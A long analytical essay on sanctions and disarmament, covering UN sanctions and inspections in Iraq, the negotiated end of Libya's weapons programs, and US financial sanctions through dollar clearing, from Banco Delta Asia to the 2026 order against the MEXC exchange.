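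The fraud fitted a wider campaign. Saddam's officials reportedly kept the bodies of infants, sometimes for months, to parade many small coffins through Baghdad at once for foreign cameras. The Iraq Survey Group repeats this account from a BBC documentary, but also says that sanctions had enormous real effects, which the campaign amplified.

Much of the harm is well established. Incomes collapsed, and inflation destroyed people's savings and pushed most of the middle class into poverty. The government could not afford to rebuild the power stations and the water and sewage works that the war had damaged. UN agencies found many malnourished children in the mid-1990s, although they, too, often had to rely on Iraqi officials. Most families came to depend on a government food ration. The ration probably helps explain why child deaths did not soar, but it also made families more dependent on Saddam.

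Several parties share responsibility for this. Coalition bombing did much of the physical damage, and Saddam refused oil-for-food for almost five years. But the Security Council had chosen sanctions that fell on the whole population, which had no say in weapons policy. Jentleson calls it misfiring when sanctions cause civilians more pain than any political gain justifies. Iraq became the standard example because of a death toll that was false, but the other evidence still makes it a good example of misfiring.

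### Narrower controls and the inspectors' return

By 2001 sympathy for ordinary Iraqis was eroding support for the embargo, and the United States and Britain proposed "smart sanctions" to preserve the parts of it that mattered most to them. At the time, any member of the Council's sanctions committee could hold up almost any contract, and the United States was blocking contracts worth several billion dollars. In May 2002 the Council adopted a list of goods with possible military uses. UN experts would check contracts against the list, and civilian goods not on it could go through without the committee's approval. Iraq still had to sell its oil through the UN account.

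This was part of a broader move toward targeted sanctions, which restrict arms, sensitive technology, or the money and travel of particular people and firms. The Council has preferred them to full trade embargoes ever since. They do less harm to civilians but also put less pressure on a government, so they are better suited to denying a state goods and money than to compelling it to change its policy. Nobody could judge how well they worked in Iraq, because the United States went to war ten months after they began.

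Smart sanctions did not bring the inspectors back. In December 1999 the Council had replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated with it. Iraq refused for almost three years. It agreed in September 2002, when President George W. Bush was openly threatening war, although Saddam also hoped that a burst of cooperation would end the sanctions.

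Inspectors returned that November with the right to go anywhere immediately. They found no nuclear program but did find a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that had flown 183 kilometers in tests. Iraq had made 76 of them, and UNMOVIC was supervising their destruction when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. They justified the invasion mainly with intelligence that later proved wrong, including the judgment, described in the US intelligence commission's *Case Study*, that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

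### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear program in 1991, and it found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had kept its nuclear scientists in the country and given many of them related work, and two of them had hidden documents and equipment in the hope of resuming enrichment one day. But the scientists' skills decayed, and by 2003 Iraq was further from a bomb than it had been in 1991.

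The investigators also believed that Saddam meant to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended, starting with missiles and chemical weapons and moving more slowly on a nuclear capability. The evidence for this is thinner, because they found no written plan and no group of officials preparing one. They relied mostly on what his former associates had heard him say or had inferred, and those men were prisoners who faced possible trial. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led much of the nuclear work, expected a revival but had never heard Saddam explicitly say he intended one. Others recalled Saddam saying that Iraq did not intend to return to its old programs if the Council kept its side of the agreement.

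Sanctions shaped these choices partly by cutting the money and imports that a weapons program would have needed. Saddam also wanted above all to have the sanctions lifted, so he put off anything that might give the Council a reason to keep them. Several ministers remembered orders to avoid banned work. This restraint was the embargo's most valuable effect, but nobody outside Iraq could see it at the time.

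Iraq had money again after 1996. The state arms-making organization's budget grew more than fortyfold in Iraqi dinars between 1996 and 2002, and Saddam raised his nuclear scientists' pay tenfold from 2001. His engineers designed missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometers but never produced any. The investigators believed that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice.

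### Did sanctions contain Iraq?

No weapons turned up after the invasion. *Containing Iraq* (2004), a *Foreign Affairs* article by George Lopez and David Cortright, who had studied UN sanctions for years, argued that this was because sanctions had worked. In their view, sanctions pressed Saddam to accept inspections and monitoring, kept most of Iraq's oil money out of his hands so that he could not rebuild his army, and stopped him from importing what he needed for banned weapons.

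Good evidence supports the argument that sanctions limited the money Iraq could spend on arms. Before 1996 Iraq could legally sell almost no oil, and afterwards most of the revenue went into an account that Saddam could not use to buy arms. Bombing or inspections could not have restricted his money in this way, and neither could ordinary export controls, which leave the buyer with cash to offer smugglers.

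Import controls also helped, and they worked best alongside inspections. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted a shipment of Russian missile gyroscopes on its way to Iraq. From 1996 exporting states had to notify the UN when they sold Iraq goods with both civilian and military uses, and inspectors in Iraq could check where the goods had gone. If they found a machine with no matching notice, they had evidence of smuggling. After inspectors left in 1998, the UN could no longer check how Iraq was using what it bought, and Iraq's purchases of restricted equipment increased.

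The leverage that sanctions gave over Iraq is harder to assess. Economic pressure probably explains why Iraq accepted monitoring in 1993, and clearly explains why it accepted oil-for-food. But Iraq revealed its electromagnetic equipment in 1991, a few months after losing a war, because inspectors had caught it, and in both 1998 and 2002 Saddam readmitted inspectors or let them work only under threat of force. Critics of sanctions can fairly say that bombs and inspectors disarmed Iraq. Lopez and Cortright can answer that without the embargo Iraq would have had little reason to put up with inspectors for seven years, and more than enough money to replace what they destroyed.

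Supporters of the war made a different objection, that containment was failing. They argued that smuggling was growing, several governments wanted to end the sanctions, and Saddam was waiting for them to end. The Iraq Survey Group's findings support much of this. But they also show that by 2003 he had spent his new income mainly on conventional arms, missiles and research, and had not restarted the nuclear program even after four years without inspectors.

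Resolution 687 offered a way to end the embargo while keeping controls on Iraq's weapons. The arms ban and the monitoring were to continue after oil exports resumed, so the Council could have let the economy recover and kept inspectors in the factories. But Saddam might have taken the oil money and then expelled the inspectors. The Council would have had to agree on new sanctions to stop him, and by the late 1990s France, Russia and China were unlikely to vote for them. American officials never tested this arrangement, because they had decided to keep the embargo until Saddam was out of power.

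## Sanctions traded for disarmament: Libya

In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The United States had offered Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, terms it never offered Saddam. American sanctions would end if he disarmed, and American officials assured him they were not trying to remove him. Libya disarmed and the sanctions ended, but in 2011 American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

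### Two sets of sanctions

American sanctions on Libya began over terrorism. In 1979 the United States put Libya on its first list of state sponsors of terrorism. The United States stopped importing Libyan crude oil in 1982 and refined products in 1985, and in January 1986 President Reagan cut off most remaining trade and froze Libyan assets. Europe bought the oil instead. Jentleson and Whytock report in *Who “Won” Libya?* that the share of Libya's oil exports going to Italy rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 33 percent in 1987.

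On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991. They demanded that Libya surrender the two men, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, compensate the families and end its support for terrorism. Libya refused, and in March 1992 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country. In November 1993 the Council froze Libyan funds abroad and banned sales of some oil equipment to Libya, but countries could still buy Libyan oil.

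None of the five demands concerned weapons programs, and Hart and Kile (2005) stress in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that the UN sanctions were unrelated to those programs. In 1996 the US Congress also threatened secondary sanctions against foreign firms that invested in Libya's oil industry. This angered European governments, whose support had made the UN sanctions effective.

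Libya's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1992 and 1998. Unemployment reached 30 percent, and inflation hit 50 percent in 1994. Low oil prices and Gaddafi's mismanagement caused some of this damage. The effect of sanctions is clearest in the oil industry, which relied on American equipment. In 1999 the head of the national oil company said his engineers were reconditioning parts from junkyards. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of the negotiations, by 2003 Libya produced half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, although OPEC quotas had also limited output.

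### A program built on the black market

Gaddafi began seeking a bomb in 1970, and China, Pakistan and India all declined to sell him one. Suppliers also refused him much of the equipment to make his own. France blocked a sale of uranium enrichment machines in 1973, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, and American pressure stopped deals with Argentina and a Belgian firm in the 1980s.

Libya turned to A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program who sold its technology abroad for profit. Khan first offered centrifuges in 1984, but Libya decided it lacked the skilled people to use them. A 1991 deal brought some designs and parts. Libya later said the 1992 UN embargo had kept the rest from arriving, so the sanctions may have slowed the nuclear program by accident. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, and Iranian scientists received some of it.

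Libya went back to Khan in 1995. His network delivered 20 complete centrifuges of a basic design in 1997 and two of a more advanced type in 2000, and Libya ordered 10,000 more of the advanced type. The network used companies and workshops in 13 countries, so it was hard for any one government to catch its orders through export controls. By early 2002 the network had also given Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

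Libya never got close to using its centrifuges or its weapon design. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) found that Libya had begun assembling three chains of centrifuges but completed none. The parts it received for the advanced model did not include the rotors, which are the hardest part to make. Libya enriched no uranium, and inspectors found no sign that it had worked on the weapon design. Few records survived, so some of these findings depend on Libya's own statements, but the inspectors found nothing that contradicted them.

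### From Lockerbie to the weapons

In early 1992 Libyan envoys approached two former American officials and seemed flexible on Lockerbie and weapons. The State Department refused to talk until Libya handed over the suspects. Libyan officials later said they had concluded that giving up the nuclear program would gain them nothing. As in Iraq, q seemed nearly as high as p. The government expanded the program in 1995.

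By 1997 African and Arab governments were pressing to have the UN sanctions lifted, and the United States feared that it could not keep them in place much longer. In August 1998 it agreed with Britain that a Scottish court could try the suspects in the Netherlands. The UN would suspend its sanctions as soon as the two men arrived, while the American sanctions would stay until the weapons issue was settled. Libya could now make one concession at a time and get something for each. It handed the men over in April 1999, after the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had assured Gaddafi in writing that the trial would not be used to undermine his government.

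Secret talks between American, British and Libyan officials began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, wrote that at the first round Libya offered to end its weapons programs. The United States did not pursue the offer, partly because it thought the programs were small and partly because the Lockerbie families wanted their case settled first. It suspended the talks in 2000 because it feared leaks during the presidential election, and resumed them in October 2001. Libya kept buying from Khan throughout this period.

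Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, reconstructs the final year from interviews with American, British and IAEA officials. Tobey served on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff. In March 2003 Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. When talks began in April, Kusa asked for a sign of good faith. Stephen Kappes of the CIA replied that Libya would get nothing until the United States had verified that it was disarming. When Gaddafi met Kappes in September, he objected to inspections but said that "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

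The CIA had informants inside Khan's network and learned that centrifuge parts were on their way to Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 3 October the ship was diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers labeled as used machine parts. They missed another container of centrifuge parts, according to IAEA officials cited by the Arms Control Association, and the ship sailed on to Libya. The Bush administration credited the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new agreement among governments to intercept such cargoes. CIA director George Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. Tobey thinks the ship would have been stopped without the initiative, but that the initiative made it easier to get German and Italian help.

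The Americans and British kept the seizure secret and showed Libya the evidence privately. Libya let in a team of experts on 19 October but still hid most of its nuclear work. On 20 November Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of the Libyan program. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over the weapon design.

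American troops captured Saddam the next day, and Gaddafi hesitated. In London on 16 December, his negotiators tried to discuss lifting sanctions first, but the Americans and British insisted that a public admission come before that. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, then telephoned Gaddafi and promised that both governments would respond well to a clear statement, which Libya made on 19 December.

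### What each side delivered

An American transport plane landed near Tripoli on the evening of 25 January 2004, as Tobey (2014) recounts in *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*. It took away about two tons of uranium gas, essential centrifuge parts and the guidance sets of Scud-C missiles. In March a ship collected the missiles and their launchers, parts for thousands of centrifuges, and a uranium conversion plant that had never operated. The weapon documents are now stored abroad under IAEA seal.

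| Date | What Libya did | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Surrendered the Lockerbie suspects | The Security Council suspended UN sanctions |
| August 2003 | Accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.7 billion | The Council lifted UN sanctions in September |
| December 2003 to March 2004 | Renounced its programs and gave up the main equipment | The United States ended its travel ban in February and eased economic sanctions in April |
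| By September 2004 | Gave up everything bought from Khan | The United States lifted its 1986 trade sanctions, and the EU ended its embargo in October |

The United States restored full diplomatic relations with Libya in 2006 and took it off its terrorism list. Libya had wanted a guarantee that Gaddafi's government would survive, but the United States never gave one. Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in 2006 in which each promised not to use force against the other.

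### Why Gaddafi agreed

Economic pressure best explains why Libya wanted a deal. Libya made its offers of 1992 and 1999 long before the Iraq war, and in 1998 Gaddafi sided with officials who wanted foreign investment against those who wanted to keep defying the West. Wyn Bowen, a scholar quoted in *They Will Laugh at Us*, points out that only the United States could give Libya what it most wanted, an end to American sanctions. But Libya expanded its nuclear program under those sanctions, and by 2003 they were doing less damage because higher oil prices had doubled its oil revenue, from less than $6 billion in 1998 to almost $12 billion a year. Libya had wanted American technology and investment for years, so that desire cannot explain why it settled in December 2003.

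Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's disarmament. Cheney often pointed out that Libya's announcement came five days after the news of Saddam's capture. The timing is poor evidence, because the Libyans had disclosed most of their nuclear program before the capture, and the capture made Gaddafi hesitate. Critics of the war reply that Libya approached the British before the invasion. But it did so only days before, when war was clearly coming, so fear may still have prompted the approach. Both governments also had reasons to shade their accounts, since Bush was running for reelection and Libyan officials found it humiliating to look frightened. The threat of war probably made Gaddafi more willing to talk, but it also made him afraid that a confession would give the Americans a reason to attack.

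The seizure of the BBC China came too late to explain why the talks began, but it changed what Libya admitted. Before October its officials had spoken of their programs only in general terms, and Gaddafi had angrily denied having any banned weapons. Foreign experts were in the country twelve days after Libyan officials learned of the seizure. The Libyans still revealed little that the Americans did not already know, until they learned from a recording that the CIA had been listening to Khan. Saif al-Islam said the discreet handling of the seizure had also reassured his father, who might have expected the Americans to use it as a pretext for war. The exposure of Khan's network meant that Libya was about to lose its main supplier, although the public learned most of the details only after Libya had disarmed.

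Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes the nuclear program as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, mostly because the Libyan state was so weak. Some officials told her that Libya had been well rewarded for giving up very little. Others, including Saif al-Islam and the head of the program, said Libya had been five years from a bomb. She finds that estimate unrealistic, but if Gaddafi believed it, he thought he was giving up something valuable. The program had been failing for thirty years, so failure alone cannot explain why Libya gave it up when it did. But the failure does make Libya a much easier case than a country with working centrifuges.

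### Three conditions for a bargain

Jentleson and Whytock argue that the success of coercion short of war depends on three conditions. Proportionality means the demand matches the means behind it. Limited pressure may change a policy, but it is unlikely to make a ruler give up power. Reciprocity means the target gets a reward for each concession and cannot get the reward otherwise. Coercive credibility means the target believes refusal will have consequences.

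They compare three periods. In the 1980s the United States was credible, since it bombed Tripoli in 1986, but it wanted to remove Gaddafi and offered him nothing. Libya responded with more terrorism. Between 1989 and 1998 the demands became more limited and the UN sanctions added pressure, but Washington rejected Libya's offers to talk. Libya supported less terrorism but expanded its nuclear program. All three conditions were met only after 1998.

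The facts support reciprocity best. Gaddafi had to give up his weapons before the United States lifted any sanctions in return. He was probably more willing to do so because UN sanctions had already ended after he settled the Lockerbie case. Credibility mattered too, but it was not enough by itself, since American threats had been credible for seventeen years before he disarmed.

Proportionality is harder to date. Jentleson and Whytock think the United States stopped trying to remove Gaddafi in 1991, when the first President Bush suspended a covert operation against him. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that removal remained the goal until 1998. Gaddafi's own belief matters more than either date, and he was still asking for reassurance in December 2003. George W. Bush and Blair protected the talks by keeping them secret from Israel and from American officials who wanted a harder line, such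 as John Bolton.

The comparison cannot show that all three conditions are necessary. Libya also faced an Islamist insurgency in the 1990s, which gave it a common enemy with the United States, and powerful officials came to want foreign trade. Jentleson and Whytock's explanation includes these domestic changes, but one country's history is not enough to separate their effects from those of American strategy.

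### After 2011

A year after the announcement, *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) praised the country as a model for changing a government's behavior without replacing the government. Gaddafi was already complaining that he had not received proper compensation or security guarantees, and he warned that other countries would not follow his example. The officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed felt cheated because the deal had not brought the economic revival they expected.

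In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he sent his forces to crush them. The next month the United States, Britain and France began air strikes, which NATO soon took over, and in October rebels killed him. According to Saif al-Islam, one of his father's greatest worries in 2003 had been that the West might support such an uprising. President Obama's advisers hardly discussed the 2003 agreement when they debated whether to intervene. A few younger staff members warned that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the others thought preventing a massacre was more urgent.

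Gaddafi had not fully kept the bargain either. After his fall, the new government found several hundred undeclared shells and other munitions filled with mustard agent. Nobody had given these weapons as a reason for the intervention because nobody knew about them at the time.

The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* reports that Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, told his followers that Iran would not make Libya's mistake. North Korea's state media have drawn the same lesson. Both countries had nuclear programs long before Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011, which gives their governments a convenient argument for what they already wanted to do. Gaddafi would probably not have had a bomb by then even if he had refused to disarm, since his program barely worked and Khan's network was gone. But his overthrow made American assurances harder to believe. A ruler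 considering disarmament now has to ask whether the next American president will honor them, and whether they will hold if his own people rebel.

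## Cutting a state off from banks and the dollar

When the US Congress threatened foreign oil companies over Libya in 1996, European governments objected and the United States never carried out the threat. In the next decade the US Treasury found a way to apply pressure without relying on those governments. Most large international banks need to make payments in dollars, and those payments usually pass through banks in the United States. A foreign bank that has to choose between access to US banks and its Iranian or North Korean customers will almost always drop the customers.

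### How a dollar payment moves

Suppose a Turkish company buys $1 million worth of vacuum pumps from a South Korean manufacturer and the contract is in dollars. The company's bank in Istanbul keeps its dollars in an account at a bank in New York, called a correspondent account. The manufacturer's bank in Seoul has a correspondent account at a different New York bank.

The Istanbul bank debits the company's account and sends a payment instruction to its New York correspondent over SWIFT, a messaging network that connects more than 11,000 institutions and holds no money. The first New York bank subtracts $1 million from the Istanbul bank's account and pays the second New York bank through either the Federal Reserve's payment system or CHIPS, a private clearing house. This step is called settlement, and both systems rely on balances at the Federal Reserve. The second New York bank then adds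 $1 million to the Seoul bank's account, so the dollars stay in the United States, and the Seoul bank credits the manufacturer.

Now suppose the pumps are really for a centrifuge plant in Iran and the Turkish company is a front. Governments could stop the payment at several points.

| Stage | Who can stop it, and how |
|---|---|
| The buyer instructs its bank | Turkey can freeze the buyer's account |
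| The Istanbul bank sends the instruction | The EU can order SWIFT, a Belgian company, to disconnect the bank |
| The first New York bank receives the instruction | The United States can make it freeze the money, reject the payment or close the Istanbul bank's account |
| The second New York bank receives the dollars | The United States has the same powers over this bank |
| The Seoul bank credits the manufacturer | South Korea can forbid the payment or freeze the account |

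The United States can block this payment because it passes through New York banks, even though neither the companies nor the pumps are American. But the banks see only what is in the payment message. If nobody has connected the Turkish company with Iran, the payment will probably go through.

### Freezes, money-laundering findings and disconnection

The most direct tool is an asset freeze. The Treasury keeps a list of people, companies and banks whose property Americans must freeze, and the freeze extends to any company at least half owned by those on the list. If a New York bank finds a listed name in a payment message, it generally has to hold the money in a blocked account rather than send it back.

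Under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) can find reasonable grounds to consider a foreign bank, or a whole country, a "primary money laundering concern". It can then choose among five special measures. The first four require American banks to keep records or collect information, while the fifth can bar them from holding correspondent accounts for the target (FinCEN 2007). American banks must also check that the target is not gaining access indirectly through another foreign bank's account. The fifth measure does not freeze the target's assets, and it requires no criminal conviction. If the target goes to court, the Treasury can show the judge classified evidence without disclosing it to the target.

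FinCEN's *Special Measures for Jurisdictions, Financial Institutions, or International Transactions* lists final rules against North Korea in 2016, China's Bank of Dandong in 2017 and Iran in 2019. North Korea and Iran were already under heavy American sanctions, so these rules mainly closed indirect routes to American banks.

In 2010 Congress added secondary sanctions on banks through the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act. The Treasury could close the American correspondent accounts of a foreign bank that knowingly did significant business with Iran's Revolutionary Guard or with Iranian banks on the American sanctions list, even if the business was in euros and legal where the bank was based. The Treasury used this power against only two banks, Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq, both in July 2012. There may have been so few penalties because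 the threat deterred nearly every other bank, as Miller's theory predicts, or because the Treasury was reluctant to cut off a large Chinese bank and risk a financial crisis.

Removal from SWIFT is better known than the loss of correspondent accounts, but it does a bank less harm. In March 2012 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, while the US Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT itself. A disconnected bank can still send payment instructions by telephone, fax or email, although these are slow and easy to get wrong, and few banks want to act on them.

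### Why banks refuse lawful business

In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving billions of dollars through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, though much of the business had been legal in Europe. Its employees had removed names from payment messages to hide the clients from American banks. The bank paid about $8.97 billion and lost the right to clear some kinds of dollar payments for a year.

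Such fines can lead banks to refuse lawful business, as an example with invented numbers shows. A bank earns $3,000 for handling a $1 million payment for medicine and spends $1,000 on checking the parties, for a profit of $2,000. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that the real buyer is under sanctions and the bank is fined $500 million. The expected penalty is $5,000, so the bank turns the business down. If the fine were $50 million, the expected penalty would be $500 and the bank would accept. Exemptions for food and medicine do little to change this calculation, because the bank is worried that its checks have missed a sanctioned buyer.

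This over-compliance means that sanctions stop more trade than the law requires, with no extra effort from the sender. It also makes them less precise, since the sender no longer decides which trade stops, and makes sanctions relief hard to deliver. In May 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them that they could do legitimate business there. Stuart Levey, who had spent years at the Treasury warning banks away from Iran, was now HSBC's chief legal officer. He replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing any new business involving Iran.

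### Banco Delta Asia

Levey had also been the Treasury's main advocate in its campaign against a much smaller bank, Banco Delta Asia. It had eight branches in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own financial regulators, and about $390 million in deposits. On 15 September 2005 the Treasury named the bank a primary money laundering concern and proposed to bar it from American correspondent accounts.

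According to FinCEN, the bank had served North Korean front companies for more than twenty years and did little to find out where their cash came from. Some of these customers had links to trade in counterfeit dollars, counterfeit cigarettes and drugs. In 2002 one North Korean-linked customer deposited over $50 million in cash, more than half the bulk cash the bank took in that year. The bank denied laundering money. *Financial Sanctions & North Korea*, an article in the *Asia-Pacific Journal*, argued that the public record contained no evidence that North Korea laundered money or counterfeited currency. FinCEN relied partly on classified sources but said its later conclusions came mainly from the bank's own documents and an accounting firm's review of them.

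Depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Macau's authorities took over the bank and froze 52 accounts linked to North Korea, which held about $25 million. The United States itself froze nothing. In December the Treasury warned banks that North Korea might try to open accounts elsewhere, and Levey visited several countries to repeat the warning. According to *In the News*, a chronology by the American nonprofit National Committee on North Korea, at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their dealings with North Korea by April 2006.

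All this happened while the American ban was only a proposal. When FinCEN made it final in March 2007, it knew of no American bank that still held an account for Banco Delta Asia.

The action also disrupted diplomacy. On 19 September 2005, four days after the Treasury's announcement, North Korea held talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea and agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons. State Department officials told the Arms Control Association that when the six governments met again in November, the North Korean delegation talked about almost nothing but the bank. North Korea then refused to return until the United States lifted its "financial sanctions". It stayed away for more than a year, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device.

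American officials did not agree on the purpose of the pressure. Officially, the action protected the American financial system and had nothing to do with the talks. But the Arms Control Association reported that some officials hoped it would make North Korea more conciliatory, while others had come to see such pressure as a way to change its government. The United States was therefore hurting North Korea without telling it what it could do to end the harm, which is a poor way to win concessions. North Korea had been working toward a bomb for decades and might well have tested one anyway, but the dispute gave it a reason to stay away from the talks while it prepared.

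### Returning $25 million

In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut its reactor at Yongbyon by 14 April, and the United States promised to settle the bank dispute within thirty days. On 14 March the Treasury closed its investigation, which left Macau free to release the accounts. But it did so by making the ban on Banco Delta Asia final, so other banks had even more reason to refuse money from it.

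American officials first disagreed about how much of the money to return, because they considered roughly half of it illicit. They agreed to return all of it after North Korea promised to spend it on humanitarian and educational purposes. The Los Angeles Times' *Frozen funds to be released to North Korea* reported that the plan was to send the money to an account at the Bank of China in Beijing. But Chinese banks did not want to handle it, and the Chinese government said it could no longer force them to, according to the South China Morning Post. North Korea also needed the consent of the account holders, some of whom had reportedly died. About $7 million belonged to customers of a foreign-run bank in Pyongyang, whose prospective investor threatened to sue.

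North Korea could have collected the $25 million in cash. Kessler (2007) reported in *North Korea Gets $25 Million Frozen by U.S. Probe* that many experts suspected the country insisted on a bank transfer to show other banks that they could deal with it again. Christopher Hill, the American envoy to the talks, spent weeks looking for a willing bank. He had to do this himself because officials thought it improper for the Treasury to ask favors of banks it policed. The American bank Wachovia considered handling the transfer but backed out.

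Central banks eventually transferred the money. Banco Delta Asia paid it to Macau's monetary authority, which sent it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed passed it to Russia's central bank, which paid a commercial bank in Vladivostok where North Korea had an unused account. The Treasury's ban applied to commercial banks and not to the Federal Reserve, so the transfer needed no exemption. Russia still wanted a guarantee that the United States would not punish Russian banks, and the American ambassador in Moscow gave one, according to *Macao Bank Allowed to Transfer $25 Million to North Korea* (2007). The money arrived in June, and North Korea shut the reactor in July, three months late.

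James Wilkinson, the Treasury's chief of staff, said the episode had shown the world how powerful the department's financial tools were. They did give the United States something that North Korea badly wanted back. But the American government, with help from China and Russia, took four months to undo the effect on a fairly small sum. A target that watched this had good reason to doubt that promised financial relief would arrive on time.

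The bank itself waited much longer for relief. It sued in 2013, and FinCEN rejected its latest petition in September 2019. FinCEN's *Repeal of Special Measure Involving Banco Delta Asia (BDA)* (2020) lifted the ban under a settlement of the lawsuit.

### Front companies, barter and other currencies

Front companies are an old way around financial exclusion, and customers of Banco Delta Asia were already using them. FinCEN found that two related companies were moving money for North Korean banks and hiding where it came from. Banco Delta Asia knew this and agreed to treat their accounts as ordinary business accounts. A front company is cheap to set up, and when the Treasury lists one, its owners can open another under a new name.

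Barter avoids banks, but each side must want what the other has, and the goods must be of roughly equal value. It works better for governments exchanging oil for machinery than for an engineer who needs a few special valves.

A third option is to pay in another currency. A payment in renminbi between two accounts in China does not pass through New York. China launched its own system for cross-border renminbi payments in 2015, and Russia built a bank messaging network after Western governments imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014. But changing currency does not remove the threat of secondary sanctions. Treasury secretary Henry Paulson said in 2007 that the risk of dealing with Iran was "present in every currency", because a bank that handled euros for Iran could still lose its dollar accounts.

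The exception is a bank with no dollar business to lose. Bank of Kunlun, which belonged to China's state oil company, kept handling payments for Iranian oil after the United States cut it off. A backer state can let one small bank be cut off and keep its large banks out of the trade. That may not support a whole economy, but a weapons program can be cheap, as South Africa's was.

European governments tried to keep trade with Iran going after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. The EU first forbade its companies to obey the revived American sanctions. Many left Iran anyway, and in November SWIFT disconnected several Iranian banks, although EU law no longer required it to. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade without sending money to or from Iran. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and a French firm bought Iranian pistachios,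 the French firm would pay the German firm through INSTEX, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower through INSTEX's counterpart in Iran.

INSTEX completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners, by then ten European governments, closed it in 2023. They blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran also had little to sell to Europe once its oil was off limits, so there were few European payments to match against exports. The larger problem was that the governments could not make exporters and their banks use INSTEX. These companies had far more business in the United States than in Iran, and American officials had warned that INSTEX and its users might lose access to the American financial system, which no European government could prevent.

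### Cryptocurrency and the order against MEXC

Cryptocurrency moves between users without a correspondent bank. A state that steals it, as North Korea does, or earns it abroad can therefore hold and send money without going through a New York bank. But most suppliers want ordinary money, so the state has to convert the cryptocurrency somewhere. In October 2026 the Treasury imposed sanctions on two Russians who had converted a few million dollars' worth for North Korean firms, according to The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (2026).

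Large exchanges do the same thing on a much larger scale. On 6 November 2026 FinCEN ordered American financial institutions to stop all transfers to or from MEXC Global, an exchange incorporated in the Seychelles. The U.S. Department of the Treasury accuses MEXC of handling at least $16 billion in illicit finance (*Operation Economic Outcast Severs MEXC Global’s Access to the U.S. Financial System*). According to *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026), that sum covers the five years to May 2026 and includes about $1 billion in direct dealings with more than 40 Iranian exchanges. Only about $22 million of it involved Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guard. By September MEXC was processing more than $1 billion a day, so the alleged $16 billion equals about two weeks of its recent business.

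FinCEN used a 2020s law on Russian money laundering that lets it act by order, without the long rulemaking it used against Banco Delta Asia. On 4 December, FinCEN postponed the start of the ban from 10 December to 9 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026).

Banco Delta Asia lost access to foreign banks before the ban on it took effect, and the same could happen to MEXC if its banks become afraid to deal with it. But MEXC's customers can keep trading one cryptocurrency for another without any bank, and they can move to a different exchange. The Russian exchange Garantex was already under American sanctions when a successor, Grinex, took over its business, and the Treasury found that MEXC was still dealing with both as recently as June 2026. The order will probably make conversion slower and more expensive for Iran and North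 Korea, but it is unlikely to stop it.

### Do financial sanctions drive states away from the dollar?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States has done both, using SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after 2001 and later using dollar clearing to isolate Iran. Farrell and Newman warn that other states will respond by building routes around the hub. In 2016 Jacob Lew, then Treasury secretary, had similarly warned that overusing financial sanctions could push business away from the dollar.

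Skeptics answer that countries that dislike American sanctions still have no better currency to switch to. A company wants to be paid in money that its own suppliers will accept, so it gains little by switching alone. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, which makes large renminbi holdings awkward. The euro has deep markets, but the EU also imposes sanctions.

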